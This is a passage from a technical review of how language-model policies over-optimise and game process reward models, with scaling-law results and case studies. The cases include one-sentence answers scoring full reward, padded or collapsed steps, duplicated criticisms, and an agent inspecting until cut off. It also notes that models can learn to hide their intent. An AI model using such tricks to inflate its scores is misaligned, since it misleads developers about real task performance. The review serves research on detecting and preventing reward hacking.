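Tan and colleagues used only Qwen models and a single judge. A judge that is easier to fool might produce smaller gains or train the policy to add superficial features to its correct answers to raise their scores.

### When every answer is wrong

Centring cannot correct a faulty process signal in a group with no right answers. All the outcome advantages are zero, so under PROGRS the process score alone determines which answers become more likely. If a policy solves a problem one time in fifty, about 92% of groups of four will have no right answers.

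In these groups, PROGRS does much the same as the process-only run that collapsed, though without dividing by the standard deviation. If all the answers to the maximisation problem were wrong, the advantage of the answer 0.75 would be just its centred score, 0.093, multiplied by λ. Training would make that answer more likely, even though it rests on a false assumption. The policy may get closer to a solution if the PRM gives higher scores to wrong answers that made real progress, but if the higher scores go to wrong answers that merely read well, the policy learns to write more of those.

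PAPO avoids this risk by ignoring the process scores of wrong answers. But the policy then learns nothing from a group with no right answer, so PAPO cannot help with problems the policy never solves.

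## Why does a learned score become unreliable when a policy is trained on it?

An answer can earn a high process score because its reasoning is good or because the PRM overrates it. Training makes both kinds of answer more likely, so a score that was fairly accurate before training can become unreliable during it. This is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The process score is a proxy, meaning that it stands in for what the developer wants. Over-optimisation means training on a proxy past the point where real quality begins to fall.

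### Selection favours overrated answers

Write the score as the sum of two parts:

**score = quality + error**

Suppose a score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Answers that score 3 then have an average quality of 1.5 and an average error of 1.5. More generally, Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that the share of a gain in score that is real quality equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. If the error has twice the standard deviation of quality, four fifths of the gain is error.

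For example, if a developer samples 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer's score is about 2.5 above average, but its quality is only 1.25 above average. Choosing by quality would have given an answer whose quality was 1.77 above average.

Training with a KL penalty divides the gain in the same way. The best policy weights each answer's original probability by exp(score/β), which raises average quality by the variance of quality divided by β, and average error by the variance of error divided by β. Centring doesn't change this, because it removes only the error that all the answers in a group share.

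Under these assumptions, though, quality keeps rising with more training, but more slowly than the score. Selection alone therefore can't explain the process-only run in which accuracy fell to 2.4% while the reward approached its maximum.

### Training moves the policy away from the PRM's data

A PRM learns from solutions that particular models wrote. As the policy changes, its answers become less like those solutions, and the PRM has to score text of a kind that was rare or absent in its training data.

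Leo Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Suppose the data contain solutions of 5 to 15 steps, and each extra step raises the chance of success by one percentage point. A model that extrapolates this trend will rate a 60-step solution 45 percentage points above a 15-step one, although the extra steps may be useless or harmful. The error is small on the original solutions and grows as the policy writes longer ones.

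This can make quality fall, because the score keeps rewarding a change after the change has stopped helping. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes how strong optimisation moves a policy into regions that the scorer's data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

### Signs of good reasoning that a policy can produce alone

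A score can also fail because it depends on something that accompanies quality without causing it. Informative answers tend to be long and good, so length predicts quality, but making an uninformative answer longer doesn't improve it. Similarly, people who reason carefully often write fluently, so a PRM can learn to treat fluency as evidence of sound logic, and a policy trained on its scores can then learn to write fluently without reasoning soundly. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tests whether ordinary reinforcement learning finds weaknesses of PRMs without anyone designing an attack.

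Correcting such a shortcut requires training the PRM on examples where fluency and correctness do not match, such as fluent solutions with a wrong step. More data like the original training set would not help, because fluency predicts correctness in those data.

Leo Gao and colleagues list a fourth possibility, in which the policy deliberately manipulates the scorer. They did not expect their results to capture this, because the GPT-3 models they used were too weak for such strategies, and they warned that the trends they measured might not hold for stronger models.

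### A measured law of over-optimisation

Measuring how quality rises and falls requires many reliable judgements, and human judgements are expensive. Leo Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model compared pairs of answers to general instructions, and they used 100,000 of these comparisons to train and validate smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

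They optimised the proxy score using reinforcement learning with PPO, usually without a KL penalty, and using best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from a fixed policy and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured how far each method had moved from the initial policy by d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers.

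These formulas fitted the gold score R, measured from the initial policy's average:

- **Best-of-n:** R = d × (α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R = d × (α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy model and the method, and this β is not the strength of the KL penalty. Leo Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

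The following curve for reinforcement learning uses the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.4. The learned score rises by 2 for each unit of d, as it would if quality and error each had a variance of 1.

| d | KL | Learned score | Quality if selection were the only problem | Quality under the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
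| 8 | 64 | 16 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 149 | 24.4 | 12.2 | About 0 |

Quality peaks where log d = α/β − 1, which is at d = 4.5 here. By d = 12.2, the policy is no better than at the start, although its learned score is higher than ever. In the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers.

Leo Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between α and the slope of the learned score to selection, and the β term mostly to distribution shift. Larger reward models had a smaller β in both formulas, while α hardly changed in reinforcement learning. In the example, a modest improvement in robustness allows much more useful training, because reducing β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to 10.3 and raises the quality there from 1.79 to 3.09.

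The curves are averages, and results for single prompts are less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to one proxy was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a remark about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

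More training data for the proxy also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Using four times as much data brought a gain, but going over the same data four times did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

Leo Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy. It kept the policy from moving further, much like stopping training early. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead states that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be sensitive to the training settings, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

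They also calculated, but did not test, the effect of retraining the reward model k times at equal distances. If the coefficients stayed the same, this would add βd log k to the final quality. New data would thus reduce the loss from distribution shift but not the loss from selection.

### What later work confirmed

The study's numbers are now mainly of historical value, since it used GPT-3 models and scores for whole answers. The general shape of its results has held up better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how the amount of comparison data limits the best quality a developer can reach, a relationship for which Leo Gao and colleagues had found no clean law.

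Their theoretical limit on the gain in quality is:

**gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})**

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving further from the initial policy can improve quality until K = log(1 + 2pM), beyond which the data can't support any further gain. This limit grows very slowly with the amount of data. If p is 0.01, it is about 2.6 for 600 comparisons and 8.7 for 300,000.

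In the experiments, the peak gain rose roughly in proportion to changes in √(log M) as M went from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well, but M and √M clearly did not fit. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates training with a KL penalty, and their proxies scored whole answers.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports the closest test on process scores. With a PRM trained on 10,000 attempts at a task, the process reward on validation data kept rising while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. The rewards from several PRMs trained on different parts of the data also kept rising. The pattern is the same, but the paper plots it against training steps rather than KL divergence, so it doesn't test either formula. The PURE and PAPO runs that used only process scores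 also ended with rising rewards and falling accuracy.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. A proxy with no such pair is unhackable, so switching to a policy that scores higher on it can never lower the true reward.

They prove that if every possible policy counts, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value.

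A proxy can rank policies differently from the true reward even when the two agree on the best and worst policies. Suppose the best policy earns 1 on both rewards, the worst earns 0 on both, and a third earns 0.4 in true reward but 0.7 on the proxy. A policy that follows the best one with probability 0.55 and the worst one otherwise earns 0.55 on both. It is therefore better than the third policy under the true reward but worse under the proxy. A mixture like this exists whenever a policy's position between the worst and the best differs between the two rewards. Excluding policies that do badly on the proxy, or that choose actions very randomly, does not remove this disagreement.

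A potential-based bonus with a final potential of zero passes the test because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A process score added directly usually fails it. In the earlier example with λ = 0.2, the combined reward ranked a policy that solved 45% of the problems above one that solved 50%, so it is hackable as a proxy for the success rate.

The result is less strict if only a finite number of policies are possible. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. Rewarding it only for the attic and the bedroom is safe in their sense, but rewarding it only for the attic is not, because that proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen. A neural network can represent infinitely many policies but not every possible one, so neither result is enough to determine whether a particular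 proxy is hackable for it.

Training on a hackable reward also won't necessarily cause harm, because the definition counts any reversal, however small and however unlikely training is to reach the policies involved. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a narrower definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. It requires a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, and counts hacking only if the best policy for the proxy is worse than the reference policy by the true reward. If the reference policy solved 30% and the trained policy solves 45% when 50% was possible, that would not count as hacking, though a developer would still want to avoid the loss.

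### Rare, enormous errors and the KL penalty

Even if no realistic proxy is perfectly safe, a KL penalty might limit the damage by keeping the policy near its starting point. This depends on how often very large errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes heavy-tailed errors from light-tailed ones. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power-law distributions are heavy-tailed, for example, and normal distributions are light-tailed.

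If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies can provably earn an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. One such policy raises the total probability of answers with rewards above a threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, and the KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which those answers became more likely.

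Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, and take c = 10. With t = 1,000, the policy gives answers with rewards above t a total probability of c/t = 1%, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, that probability falls to 0.001% and the divergence to about 0.0003, yet the average reward still rises by at least about 10. If the chance of a reward above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, the divergence would be about 10 for both values of t.

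If the enormous rewards are errors and true quality has light tails, such a policy is hardly better than the reference model. Nearly all its answers are the same as before, and its high average reward comes from a few answers that the reward model scores far too highly. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist but not that training will find them, and they think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow.

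They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty lets quality grow without limit. Unlike the result about heavy tails, this one requires independence.

Rewards from real reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two models and found that the rewards were mostly close to normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

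Kwa and colleagues suggest that Leo Gao and colleagues still saw quality fall because the scorer's errors were not independent of quality. Suppose a scorer rates excellent and terrible answers exactly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go to overrated mediocre answers. In Kwa and colleagues' numerical version, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and errors occur only when quality is between −1 and 1. They give the average quality of the highest-scoring answers as 0 in the limit. Working through the example gives 1, the top of the range where errors occur. Either value supports their point, because quality stops growing even though the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality.

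For process scores, the heavy-tailed case is probably a smaller worry than distribution shift and dependent errors, which affect bounded scores too. A mean or minimum of step scores between 0 and 1 can't produce an enormous reward, though a sum over many steps can become large, as in the answer padded with empty steps that earned a return of 146.

### Are process scores more exposed than scores for whole answers?

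A process score gives the policy more judgements to exploit because every step is scored. Training can reinforce phrases that the PRM overrates at any step, and a PRM that judges each step separately may give high scores to a series of correct remarks that never solve the problem.

But averaging more judgements can also reduce error. If the errors on ten steps are independent and have equal variance, their mean has a tenth of that variance. If quality and single-step error both have a variance of 1, averaging ten steps reduces the share of a score gain that is error from a half to about 9%. Averaging helps less if the errors share a cause, such as a fluent style. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the share is about 35%. Training also makes shared errors more likely, because a policy that learns an overrated habit will repeat it at every step.

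The rule for combining step scores is another source of variation. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared multiplying the scores with taking their geometric mean, which corrects for the number of steps. With one Qwen PRM on 500 MATH problems, the two rules chose different solutions to 216 problems but showed no clear difference in accuracy, with 372 and 369 correct answers. The choice of rule affects which reasoning gets rewarded, though the study only tested selection among finished solutions.

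Step labels can make a learned score even less reliable. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are labelled "correct", but only 14.2% of the full solutions are correct. A wrong solution usually contains many sound steps before its first error. A PRM that called every step correct would be right about 73% of the time, and ordinary training with cross-entropy loss encourages a bias towards calling steps correct. The survey by Zheng and colleagues warns that automatic labels can pass on the errors of the programs and models that make them.

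Agrawal and colleagues report the following results on PRMBench, a benchmark for judgements of individual steps:

| Model | Correct steps recognised | Wrong steps recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 82.9% | 58.2% |

Qwen-PRM-7B accepts more than two thirds of the wrong steps. If 73.1% of all steps were correct, as in PRM800K, about 21% of the steps it accepted would be wrong, compared with 27% of all steps. GenPRM-7B catches far more errors but rejects nearly half of the correct steps. Both models judged fixed text, so their error rates may be higher on answers from a policy trained on their scores.

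Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. They prove this for best-of-n with a binary scorer. If the policy is right with probability p and the scorer accepts all the right answers and a fraction a of the wrong ones, accuracy can't exceed p/(p + (1 − p)a), however many answers the developer samples. With p = 0.5 and a = 0.69, the limit is 59%. If the scorer instead rejects some right answers but accepts no wrong ones, accuracy still approaches 100%, though it takes more samples.

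Rejecting correct steps does more harm in reinforcement learning than this suggests, because a low score makes the policy less likely to use a valid method again. If its errors were independent, a scorer that accepts 95.4% of correct steps and 69.3% of wrong ones would, under the minimum rule, pass a sound ten-step solution about 62% of the time and one with a single wrong step about 45% of the time. The scorer still favours the sound solution, but not by much, and it often penalises long correct work.

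Agrawal and colleagues' method, PRISM, trains a PRM to rank a correct step above a wrong one when both follow the same earlier steps. On PRMBench, it reduced the share of wrong steps the PRM accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, which still leaves a policy many errors to exploit.

The argument for process scores is that judging each step can locate a mistake that a single score would miss. *ScalePRM* (2025) compared learned scorers in the same reinforcement learning set-up. Policies trained with a scorer that judged whole answers averaged 33.5% accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy was only slightly higher, at 34.0%, when the scorer judged each step directly, but rose to 41.1% when it wrote out a check before judging each step. The comparison did not measure how far each score rose above real quality, so a scorer that did well in it could still fail under longer training.

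## How have policies gamed process rewards?

A policy games a process reward when it raises its process score through behaviour that does not help with the task. Showing this requires a rising process score, an independent measure of task performance that stalls or falls, and an identified behaviour that earns the extra score.

Any one of these alone has other explanations. Accuracy can fall because the learning rate is too high. A process score can rise while accuracy stays flat because the policy now gives better reasons for answers it already got right, which may be what the developer wanted. Usually the only way to tell which explanation is right is to read the outputs.

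### Measuring the task independently

Mathematics answers can be checked independently against a key, but open-ended tasks have no key, so researchers often use a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes such a test for policies rewarded by a language model that applies a rubric. Every 20 training steps, the policy responds to prompts unlike those in its training set, and both the training judge and a stronger model from a different family grade each response. The test also counts the criteria that the training judge accepts but the stronger judge rejects.

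The second judge can be biased and still be useful. If it is always 0.1 harsher than the training judge, its scores are lower but still rise and fall with the training judge's. A constant bias therefore can't explain why the training judge's average would rise from 0.6 to 0.9 while the second judge's fell from 0.5 to 0.4. The divergence could still come from a bias that depends on the responses. If the second judge marks long responses down and the policy's responses get longer, the second judge's scores may fall even though quality has not.

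*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as an increase during training in the part of the score that comes from the judge's bias, while the true reward stays flat or falls. Accuracy does not have to drop, so the definition can apply even to policies that could solve hardly any problems to begin with.

A second judge can also miss gaming if it applies the same rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat its base model when strong judges used the rubric, but lost to it when judges of the same class compared the responses without a rubric. The rubric rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised wordiness, factual errors and irrelevance. These scores were for whole responses, but a judge can also apply its criteria correctly to every step and still reward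 the wrong behaviour because the criteria omit something important.

### Training on a PRM's scores alone

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues used GRPO to train a policy on PRM scores, with no reward for a correct answer. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, on AIME 2024 problems and tried two PRMs.

Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the chance of success after each step, so the reward was its score after the last step. The policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. Its average reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while its accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems.

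To find out what earned the extra score, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the policy's solutions to new problems from AIME 2025 without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy scored 0.246, so 43% of the gain from training (0.169 of 0.395) came from wording.

Tiwari and colleagues call the other 57% the content component, but it is not evidence of better reasoning. Accuracy on the training problems was close to zero, so most of that content was probably wrong too. The 57% may come from other features that the PRM overrates and rephrasing preserves, such as the order of the steps.

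One policy's reward was the lowest score that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave to any step of its solution, because that model identifies the first mistake. The reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

That sentence contains no mathematical mistake, so it exploits the minimum rule much as the "Thank you" replies did in Cheng and colleagues' runs.

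### Could tests before training have predicted this?

Tiwari and colleagues also tested PRMs on fixed text. They edited existing solutions or the accompanying questions in eight ways and compared the scores before and after. For these tests they used the Qwen PRM and a larger Skywork model with 7 billion parameters.

| Edit | Average change, Qwen 7B | Average change, Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
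| Make the wording longer | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

A good PRM would ignore the first two edits and change its score sharply for the next two. Both PRMs ignored changes of wording, but the Skywork model's score hardly changed when an unfounded assumption was added. The paper contradicts itself about a further edit, which pairs a solution with an unrelated question. Its text says that the Skywork model reliably penalises these pairs and the Qwen model mostly misses them, but in its results the average drop in score is larger for Qwen (0.32 against 0.20).

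The Qwen PRM gave a solution nearly the same score whether or not the problem was included. This is a warning sign, because such a scorer has little basis for penalising an opening sentence that would fit any problem.

The rephrasing result suggested that wording hardly affects the score, but wording accounted for 43% of the gain in the Skywork training run. The comparison is inexact because the static tests used the larger Skywork model. Still, tests on ordinary solutions can't cover the unusual phrasing that a policy may learn during training.

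The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites work that found a strong length bias in PRMs, which scored longer steps higher even when the logic was the same. The edits in *Reward Under Attack* showed no such bias, so the bias probably varies between PRMs.

Tiwari and colleagues also searched automatically for text that raises a flawed solution's score when added to it. The search worked well on the small Skywork model, and the text it found also raised scores on problems that the search had not used. The search worked much less well on the larger Skywork model and not at all on the Qwen model.

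Yet it was the Qwen PRM's score that the policy pushed to the maximum within 100 steps. This is probably because the search had to add text to a flawed solution, and under the minimum rule, added text can't make up for a bad step that the PRM has already found. The policy had the easier option of leaving out the solution. Resistance to one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence that a PRM is safe to train on.

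### How far do these results generalise?

The two training runs used a small policy and about 30 very hard problems. The policy could hardly ever raise its score by solving a problem, so almost all of the increase had to come from features that the PRM overrated. The Skywork run therefore shows that a score can rise without any progress on the task. It doesn't show that gaming replaces good reasoning a policy already had, because this policy's accuracy was near zero from the start. PAPO's process-only run is better evidence of such a loss, since a much more capable policy fell to 2.4% accuracy.

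Training on a PRM alone does not always end this way. *ScalePRM* trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 17,000 problems of mixed difficulty. Its 14-billion-parameter PRM wrote out a check of each step and then gave a verdict on the whole solution, and that verdict was the reward. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 3.3% to 30.0%. The policy, problems and PRM differ in too many ways to identify which difference mattered, but the policy in *ScalePRM* could often earn reward by solving the problem.

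*ScalePRM* also describes policies that exploited such PRMs by appending an already solved problem, inflating the number of steps, or collapsing the whole solution into one step.

Under one of the paper's reward formulas, a policy can raise its reward by changing the number of steps. The reward is 0.4 times the share of steps that the PRM marks as correct, plus 0.6 if the PRM accepts the whole solution. If the PRM marks two of five steps as correct and rejects the solution, the reward is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Adding 15 trivial but correct steps raises the share to 17 out of 20 and the reward to 0.34, although the solution is no better. A solution written as a single step also gets the full 0.4 from the first part of the formula if the PRM marks that step as correct.

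### An agent that kept inspecting

The Skywork and Qwen runs gave no reward for correct answers, so they don't show what happens when a process score is added to a base reward. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu tested that combination on an agent that edits film trailers. The agent, Qwen3.5-9B, can run commands, look at frames and measure sound. It gets at most 100 turns per task, and each turn may include several tool calls.

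The four kinds of task were choosing shots (Content Selection), putting them in order (Narrative Sequencing), trimming them (Rough Cut), and adding sound and transitions (Fine Cut). The agent trained on 716 tasks from 43 films, and its final test used 81 tasks from six other films, with four attempts at each.

The outcome reward ranged from 0 to 1 and was based on comparison with the released trailer, a language model's judgement of the result (Gemini 3.1 Pro), or both. A missing or invalid result scored zero. For the process score, Gemini 3.8 Flash rated each turn −1, 0 or +1, and Zhao and colleagues averaged three ratings. They standardised each turn's score against the scores of the same turn in other attempts at the task, then added it to the outcome advantage with a weight of λ = 0.5.

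With this weight fixed, the process reward kept rising through training while the outcome reward fell after update 30, out of 50. The final test gave these results:

| Measure | Before training | Outcome reward only | λ fixed at 0.5 | λ reduced to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Content Selection | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Rough Cut | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
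| Fine Cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Attempts cut off by a limit | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Turns per attempt | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Tool calls per attempt | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |

After training with the fixed weight, about 143 of the 324 test attempts hit a limit, compared with one after training on outcomes alone. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. In Content Selection, it did worse than before training. Its score of 0.482 was almost the same as the 0.478 an agent would get by selecting every shot.

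The judge's instructions help explain this behaviour. A turn earned +1 if it produced new and relevant information, a verified correction or a substantial improvement to the edit. Routine file operations earned 0. Repetition earned −1 only in narrow cases, such as running the same command with the same output three turns in a row. An agent could avoid the penalty by looking at slightly different frames each time. None of these rules depended on how many turns were left.

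Comparing turns with each other can penalise an attempt for finishing. Suppose six attempts are still running at turn 40. Five inspect another clip and earn +1, while the sixth saves its result, which the judge scores 0 as a routine file operation. The mean is 0.83 and the standard deviation is 0.41, so the saving turn gets a process advantage of about −2.0. Multiplied by 0.5, this is about −1.0, as large as a typical outcome advantage. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it follows from their formula if the judge scores the final turn this way.

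Fine Cut was the exception. The fixed weight still beat outcome reward alone there, by 0.239 to 0.201. The agent trained on outcomes used about 65 turns on Fine Cut and 32 to 38 on each of the other tasks, while the agent with the fixed weight used 70 to 85 turns on all four. Extra inspection probably did less harm on Fine Cut because the task already needed many turns.

Fine Cut also needed feedback on individual turns more than the other tasks did. In the untrained agent's attempts, the process judge rated 36% of Fine Cut turns as negative and 17% as positive. On the other tasks, it rated 9% to 12% as negative and 43% to 55% as positive. The outcome reward doesn't distinguish good turns from bad ones, which matters more when an attempt contains many of both.

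### Reducing the process weight to zero

Zhao and colleagues then tried removing the process score partway through training. They kept λ at 0.5 up to update 20 and reduced it to zero by update 30, using this formula for update u:

**λ = 0.5 × (1 − (u − 20)/10)³**

The weight falls from 0.36 at update 21 to 0.06 at update 25, and it is zero from update 30 onwards, when only the outcome reward remains.

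A limit cut off 6.2% of attempts instead of 44.1%, and the overall score rose to 0.447, the highest of any method. The agent still looked at almost as many frames per attempt as the agent with the fixed weight (130 compared with 144), and phrases that suggest reconsideration, such as "let me recheck", appeared in 36% of its turns, compared with 25%. These phrases don't show that the agent found or corrected an error, but it could keep the behaviour that the process score had encouraged and still finish the task.

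Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, with the same random seed. The four attempts at each test task show how much the finished agent's performance varies, but not how much results vary between training runs. A jump from one unfinished attempt to 143 is unlikely to be chance, but another pair of runs could change or reverse a difference as small as the one between 0.447 and 0.413.

The run with the falling weight also wasn't independent, because it started from the fixed-weight run's agent at update 20. Zhao and colleagues chose when to reduce λ after seeing the fixed-weight run's curves. A developer starting a new task has no such curves and might remove the process score too early or too late.

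Most of the advantage over outcome reward alone came from one task type, Fine Cut, which makes up 26 of the 81 test tasks and contributed about 0.030 of the 0.034 difference in the overall score. Narrative Sequencing also improved, from 0.500 to 0.552, while the other two types were slightly worse. Fine Cut scores are less certain than scores based on an answer key because they come entirely from a language model's judgement.

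### Critics that repeated themselves

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports gaming by a policy that is itself a reward model. The policy reads two responses to a prompt, criticises them and picks one as better. The base reward is 1 for the correct choice.

A guess between two responses is right half the time, so a process score is useful for assessing the reasoning behind a choice. Even strong models often chose correctly for poor reasons. Critiques were flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Wang and colleagues therefore added a process reward for critiques that resembled those written by people. A language model picked out the main points in the model's critique and the human one, then compared them.

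The reward at first measured recall, the share of the human critic's points that the policy also made. The policy learned to write too many criticisms, which raised its training reward but lowered its benchmark results. Recall has no penalty for irrelevant points, so if the human made three points and the policy lists 20 that include all three, recall is 100%.

They replaced recall with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the policy's points that match the human ones. In the same example, precision is 15% and F1 is 0.26. The policy earned the process reward only if F1 was above 0.5, so it would get none for the long list.

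In longer training runs, the policy also raised its process reward by repeating identical criticisms many times. Its responses became extremely long, and the outcome reward fell. This meets all three conditions for gaming, but Wang and colleagues give no figures, so we can't tell how far the outcome reward fell.

Repetition can raise F1 if the model that compares the critiques counts every copy as a separate match. Suppose a person made one point, and the policy makes that point and three others. Precision is 1/4 and F1 is 0.4, so the critique gets no reward. If the policy repeats the matching point three more times, four of its seven points appear to match. F1 rises to 0.73, and the critique gets the reward even though it contains nothing new. In response, Wang and colleagues told the comparison model to check for repeated arguments first.

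The final method gives the process reward only when the choice is correct. If the run with repeated criticisms used the same rule, the rule did not prevent the gaming. The policy could still increase its reward by repeating criticisms when its choice was correct, even as it made fewer correct choices.

Wang and colleagues also trained a version that gave the process reward for wrong choices. The similarity between its critiques and the human ones stopped improving or declined late in training. Its average score on seven benchmarks was 62.8%, against a reported 64.8% for the full method. However, the full method's seven separate scores average 63.4%, so the measured drop from rewarding wrong choices was about 0.6 percentage points, not 2.

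### Cases with weaker evidence

The guide *What Broke & Why* reports a similar divergence in an agent that received separate rewards for correct answers and for desirable behaviour. At step 1,302, the total reward was still rising, and only the falling accuracy on held-out problems showed that training was going wrong.

Changing the weights can help with this kind of gaming if it removes the incentive altogether. The trailer-editing agent whose process weight fell to zero by update 30 had far fewer attempts cut off than the one whose weight stayed fixed. The guide argues that changing the weights only moves the gaming elsewhere, because the agent can always collect the behaviour rewards without being correct. That is plausible for weights that stay positive.

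*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) added a reward for retrieving relevant documents to the reward for a correct final answer. An agent could earn the retrieval reward even if its answer was wrong. With a weight of 0.1, the retrieval reward did not significantly improve performance under either PPO or GRPO, and larger weights lowered performance.

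This result is not enough to show gaming. Performance fell as the retrieval reward's weight increased, but the study does not identify a behaviour that earned this reward at the expense of the answer. It argues that the retrieval reward did not help because the outcome reward already teaches the agent to search well, since good searches lead to correct answers. The extra reward may simply have diverted training from the answer.

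In the clearer cases, anyone who read the outputs could see the gaming. It may become harder to see if developers try to train away its signs, because Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising a model's visible reasoning can teach it to hide its intent.

### The cases compared

The table includes the runs by Gao, Xu and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Tan and colleagues from earlier sections.

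| Case | Scorer | Behaviour | What rose | What fell or stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Under Attack*, Skywork run | PRM estimating the chance of success | Elaborate but wrong solutions in wording the PRM overrated | Process score, from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Accuracy, which peaked at 3–4% |
| *Reward Under Attack*, Qwen run | PRM looking for the first mistake | One empty opening sentence | Process score, to 1.0 | Accuracy, to 0% |
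| Zhao and colleagues | Language model rating each turn | Inspection and checking until the attempt hit a limit | Process reward | Overall score, 0.334 against 0.413 for outcome reward alone |
| Wang and colleagues, recall | Share of human points covered | Excessive numbers of criticisms | Training reward | Benchmark results |
| Wang and colleagues, longer runs | F1 similarity to human critiques and a model trained to predict the resulting reward | Identical criticisms repeated | Process reward and length | Outcome reward |
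| Gao, Xu and colleagues | PRM, with step scores added up | Many short, empty steps | Return, to 146 in one answer | Accuracy, from 24.9% to 11.2% |
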